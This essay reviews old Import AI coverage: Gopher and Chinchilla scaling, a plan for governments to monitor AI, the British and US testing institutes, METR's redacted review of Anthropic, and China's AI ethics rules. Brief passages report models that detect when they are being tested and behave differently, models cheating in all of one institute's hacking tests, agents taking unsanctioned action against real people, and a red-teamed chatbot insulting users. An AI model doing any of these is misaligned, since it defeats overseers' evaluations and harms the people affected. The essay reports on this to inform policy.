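Performance in mathematics and logic improved much less. On abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, Gopher did worse than some smaller models in the same family. In conversation it gave 2 as the value of e^(iπ) + 1 (the answer is 0) and then denied having any doubts about its answers. Rae and colleagues rightly thought that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning. Developers later made most of their progress on such reasoning by training models to work through long chains of steps on problems with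 checkable answers. In late 2026, coding agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reasoning models now help to prove new theorems, including the quantum theorem that Clark reported in *Import AI 480*.

In issue 277, Clark reported the uneven effect of size accurately but was less careful about data. He told readers that MassiveText contained about 2.3 trillion tokens, but not that DeepMind had used only 300 billion of them, or 12.8%. In the item on GLaM just above, he wrote that part of Gopher's improvement came from the size of its dataset. GPT-3 had also trained on 300 billion tokens, so the amount of text cannot explain why Gopher did better, though the choice of text may well explain it. Clark also left out another model that DeepMind announced with Gopher, which looks up relevant passages in its training data as it works. With 7 billion parameters,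 it predicted text about as well as GPT-3 while using less than a tenth of the training compute.

### Fixing harms downstream

Clark gave more space to DeepMind's view that developers can often deal with a model's harms better "downstream", after pre-training, through fine-tuning, monitoring and rules for particular uses. He quoted the passage only up to the words "has several benefits", which left out the reasons for this view.

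One reason is that a company rarely trains a very large model, because of the cost, and can correct a mistake much faster in a later stage. Another is that the right behaviour depends on the use. A chatbot should avoid abusive language, but a translation system may have to reproduce it to be accurate. The same model may even need to write polite answers and recognise rude ones. Rae and colleagues found that their larger models were more likely to respond to toxic prompts with toxic text but were also better at identifying such text, so filtering it out of the training data might weaken a model's ability to detect toxicity as well as its tendency to produce it.

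Downstream fixes have to work, though, and DeepMind's own evidence was mixed. When the researchers gave Gopher a prompt telling it to be respectful, its toxicity no longer rose with model size. But when colleagues used another copy of Gopher to write hostile questions, the prompted version insulted the user and recited discriminatory jokes. Rae and colleagues conceded that if a fix fails downstream, the mistake stays until somebody retrains the model. That matters more if hundreds of products share one model, as the Stanford group expected, because each product's developer would then need a fix that works. Clark did not mention the concession or the failed test in his newsletter.

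### Chinchilla

Four months after announcing Gopher, DeepMind showed that the model was far too big for its compute budget. The compute needed to train a dense model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed budget, a developer who chooses a larger model must therefore train it on less text.

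Until then, most developers had followed a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic with Clark. It implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the model size. The error was lowest at an intermediate size. It was higher for smaller models, and also for larger ones, because the compute ran out before they had been trained on enough text.

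They also fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average prediction error (its "loss"), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as it trains on more text, so past a certain point a developer gains more from adding text than from adding parameters. All the methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should roughly triple. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake largely to the schedule for reducing the size of each adjustment during training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for short and long runs, which made the short runs look worse than they needed to.

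For Gopher's budget, the best size came out at between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, to check:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the rough formula | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
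| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading) | 71.6% | 82.3% |

The formula gives Chinchilla about 17% more training compute than Gopher, but it is only an approximation, and Hoffmann and colleagues treated the two budgets as equal. Chinchilla's MMLU score, published in March 2022, was already higher than the forecasters had expected for June 2023. Chinchilla also takes about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher. The comparison is imperfect, since DeepMind also changed the training algorithm slightly and had only these two runs at full scale. But Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and DeepMind had predicted the result from small experiments.

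Megatron-Turing looks worst by this standard. Microsoft and Nvidia trained its 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. In issue 270, Clark took the model as a sign that the competition to build the largest models "continues unabated", and quoted Microsoft's claim that bigger models kept getting better "with seemingly no end in sight". He described the race correctly, since the companies were competing on size, and he could not have known that they were using much of their compute badly. But to see that, his readers most needed the number of training tokens, which he left out for both Megatron-Turing and Gopher.

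Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter did not become a permanent rule either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users now often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests, which costs more in training but makes each answer cheaper.

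## What governments should do: the monitoring proposal and China's ethics norms

In 2021, outsiders knew little about Codex, Wu Dao or Gopher beyond what their makers chose to publish. Clark wanted governments to collect their own information. At the end of August, he and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a plan for this. In issue 265, Clark asked readers who worked in government to get in touch, "as I want to help make this happen".

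### The proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) began with cases in which technology had caught governments off guard. Facial recognition, deployed by companies such as Clearview AI, and deepfakes had both spread widely before most governments had a policy on them. Officials had good statistics on inflation and road traffic, but for AI they mostly consulted experts when an issue arose, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark thought many of the surprises were avoidable, because the technologies had been in research for over a decade and AI researchers publish so much of their work.

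They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing this repeatedly so that officials can see changes. They wanted governments to apply both to AI systems already in use, testing them for bias, reliability in new conditions and possible misuse. Governments would also follow research by counting papers in each field and tracking benchmark scores, compute and data. A government that noticed a jump in work on AI for hacking, for example, could put more money into cyberdefence. Since language models generally improve with more compute, governments could also look at who was using a lot of it to see which companies were likely to have powerful systems soon.

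Whittlestone and Clark's fullest example is facial recognition. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unequally across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The next year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred systems and found large differences between demographic groups. But each study tested systems at only one point in time, and companies keep updating their products. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeatedly test commercially available systems on existing sets of photographs and publish rankings.

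Suppose a police force is choosing between two systems that make equally few mistakes overall, but one makes most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women. A ranking by group would show this, and the force could buy the other system. A regulator could use the same tests to check that a product still met a legal limit on bias after an update. If every system did badly on the same group, the government could pay for a better dataset. The photographs already exist, so nobody would need to collect new ones of the public.

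Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and own the core data and tools, but could pay universities or companies for specialist work. Doing much of the work in-house would give governments technical staff who could advise other departments. The plan's options ranged from extra money for existing teams to a new department.

They saw that a government might set up a measurement body whose results never reached decision-makers. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small pilot projects, each for officials with a particular question. One pilot would survey which groups of people were missing from AI datasets, another would keep a national record of harm caused by AI, and a third would track who controlled the talent, data and computing power.

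Whittlestone and Clark also admitted that some things are hard to measure. Robots are difficult to compare because laboratories differ and hardware breaks. Amazon ran an annual contest for robots that pick items off shelves from 2015 to 2017, then dropped it because, as they understood it, progress had been slower than the company hoped. They added that test scores could not capture all of a system's effects on society, which would need separate research.

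### Reception and objections

VentureBeat summarised the plan without criticising it in the week it came out, and listed related efforts, including the public registers of algorithms in Amsterdam and Helsinki. Clark also pointed readers to a Twitter analysis by Juan Mateos-Garcia of Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and to a podcast on which the investor Matt Clifford interviewed both authors for nearly two hours. Clifford, who is named in the paper's acknowledgements for discussions or comments on drafts, was a sympathetic host. More searching criticism came later, when governments were starting to do this kind of work.

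The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) that a model can score well on a test because its developer trained it on the questions, deliberately or not. The institute also found few standard tests for bias or wider social effects. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) thought better tests could not fully solve the problem, because any measure gets worse once people aim for it. They compared AI testing with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which the cars' software detected a test and changed how the engine ran. AI models can now sometimes detect when someone is testing them, and may behave differently without any engineer intending it. Gasser and his co-authors wanted several evaluators with different incentives, and wanted benchmarks to expire unless somebody showed that they still worked.

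As a partial answer, Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments track scores on ImageNet, a standard collection of images, alongside scores on harder versions of it, such as one made up of photographs that confuse existing systems. If only the standard ImageNet score rises, the progress is narrower than it looks. This helps when a test is no longer informative, but not when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

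Two years later, in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark (2023) was much less confident about the state of testing. He compared testing to walking through a car park full of rakes, and said policymakers wrongly assumed that good tests already existed. He thought a government team would be useful just by finding out how hard testing was. This is a fair point, but it weakens the 2021 argument, which relied on AI researchers already having many measures that governments could use.

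At least one government, Britain's, has hired the technical staff that monitoring needs, with a budget of about £100 million. This answers the obvious practical objection that governments can't hire such people. Clark's 2023 essay listed a staff of 15 to 20, mostly engineers and researchers, and he warned that a government team without technical skills would end up believing whatever industry told it. By May 2024 Britain's institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and in December 2025 the UK government (2025) called its testing team the largest in any government-backed AI body.

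Companies can also withhold the most important information. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark said they did not want governments to have more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. That access was enough to test a facial recognition product, but not to learn GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, which OpenAI refused to disclose in 2023, citing competition and safety.

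Whittlestone and Clark both later asked for more than their monitoring proposal had. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, suggested that leading laboratories regularly share information with the government. Clark wanted government experts to be able to test a model for dangerous uses before its release.

The footnote was also convenient for AI developers, and Clark had co-founded one, Anthropic. The paper's acknowledgements include that company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Whittlestone worked at a university, and she and Clark warned that without government involvement, industry would end up writing the standards for its own products. In a Twitter thread, Clark (2022) wrote that a surprising amount of AI policy work at large technology companies was meant to direct governments' attention away from some area of progress.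 In the 2023 essay, which he said might not match Anthropic's views, he expected companies to capture their regulators unless governments acted soon. Although he understood this danger, his first proposal still let companies decide what outsiders could see.

### The testing institutes

The paper's influence is clearest in *Keeping an eye on AI*, in which the Ada Lovelace Institute took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from Whittlestone and Clark and urged the British government to start small pilot projects immediately.

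Britain set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute was founded to examine and test new kinds of AI so that the government understood them, which was close to what Whittlestone and Clark had wanted. There is also a personal link, since TIME reports that Clifford helped design the taskforce. But these connections do not show that the idea came from the paper, and by 2023 many other people were calling for such tests.

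The institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the agency that ran the facial recognition tests. It too began as an AI Safety Institute, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

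Neither body began with a legal power to demand a model or block its release, and both depend on agreements with companies. The AI Security Institute described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft. These arrangements give the institute much better access than a customer has, but a company can refuse that access.

Governments have made less progress on the other half of the 2021 plan, tracking how people use AI. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) found that governments had little idea how different sectors were using AI. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release was still less developed than testing before it.

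### A test anyone can read about

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built for testing AI hackers. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had gone through a security review, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

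The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test shows what the model is capable of, but not what a criminal could do with the public version against a company that is watching its systems. Defences can matter a lot. In an American navy experiment that Clark covered in issue 265, planting several fake computers in a simulated network cut an automated attacker's success rate from 80% to below 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra is far stronger than that attacker, and nobody knows how well such tricks would work against it.

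This is close to the early warning that Whittlestone and Clark had in mind. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences now. The result took about a day or less to reach the officials who could use it. However, an ordinary customer could not have run the test, because customers cannot turn the safeguards off.

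Testing has also turned out to carry a risk that Whittlestone and Clark did not discuss. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It had reported in July that it found models cheating in every one of its hacking tests.

### What METR could not publish

An outside body can test a model fairly easily once it has access, but finding out what is happening inside the company is much harder. From August to October 2026, METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing.

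METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noted that the speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

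Readers cannot tell which figure is best. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

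In the public version of an earlier document, released in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR saw, was less sure. It put the best estimate just under two but called a higher figure plausible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

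Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research would help others use it. But a government inspector could read such evidence and keep it secret, as tax inspectors do with company accounts. METR could see it only because Anthropic agreed. Under the customer-access rule in the 2021 footnote, a government would have seen less than METR did. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that if governments did not measure AI, companies would fund others to do it in ways that suited them. METR does not fit this exactly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. But Anthropic still decided what the public could read.

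### China's ethics norms

A few weeks after presenting the monitoring paper, Clark wrote about China, whose government has much more control over its companies. An expert committee there had issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* on 25 September 2021. Clark attributed the document to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had set up the committee in 2019 and published the norms on its website.

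The norms have 25 articles in six chapters. The first chapter sets out six basic requirements: improve human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy, keep AI under human control, make people accountable for it, and teach them about its ethics. The next four chapters add 18 specific requirements for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. For instance, developers should try to avoid bias when they collect data and design algorithms, and suppliers should tell users clearly when a product contains AI.

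The most demanding article, on human control, says people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and shut the system down. But the norms set no penalties and name no body to enforce them. The last chapter only invites government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules.

In issue 268, Clark noted that the Chinese government used AI in ways that many commentators thought unethical. (Two months before the norms appeared, Henan province had issued its tender for a system to track journalists.) Still, he thought the document carried "more clout" than similar ones from Western governments because the Chinese state has so much control. He also expected China to promote its own idea of AI ethics abroad within a few years.

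As law, the norms carried no more weight than a Western code of conduct. They did show where policy was going, and binding rules soon followed:

| Chinese rules on | In force from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Companies register influential algorithms with the state and let users switch recommendations off |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Providers label material that could mislead people |
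| Public generative AI services | August 2023 | Providers of services that could sway public opinion pass a security assessment |
| Ethics review of research | December 2023 | Institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research set up review committees |
| AI-generated content | September 2025 | Providers add visible labels and hidden markers |

The ethics review rules are the closest successor to the norms, and the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on them. But most of the other rules came from the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, which had published its draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, a month before the norms. VentureBeat mentioned that draft in its article on the monitoring paper. Clark did not mention it in issue 268, although it was a better sign than the norms of what China would enforce. In August 2022, he wrote on Twitter that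 China's AI policy was much better developed than Europe's or America's, particularly on synthetic media. That was reasonable at the time, since the European Union had proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in April 2021, but it did not come into force until August 2024.

China's rules also required companies to give the government some of the information that Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to have. Officials can see from the register of algorithms which systems are in use and roughly how they work. Under Chinese technical guidance from 2024, chatbot developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions, some of which check for discrimination and others for politically forbidden content. Whittlestone and Clark had argued that governments should set the goals of measurement so that it would serve the public, but whether it does depends on the government.

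Clark's forecast about China's ambitions abroad came true quickly. In November 2022 China submitted a paper on the ethical governance of AI to the United Nations. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for ethics reviews and accountability but also for every country's equal right to develop AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. These proposals are broader than the 2021 ethics norms Clark was reading, with at least as much attention to national sovereignty and access to technology as to the personal rights in those norms.

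Clark also wondered whether Western governments would invest enough to offer an alternative. They have done so partly through the testing institutes, which formed an international network in 2024 to agree on how to evaluate advanced AI. China was not a founding member, but it had signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023 and co-sponsored an American UN resolution on safe AI in March 2024.
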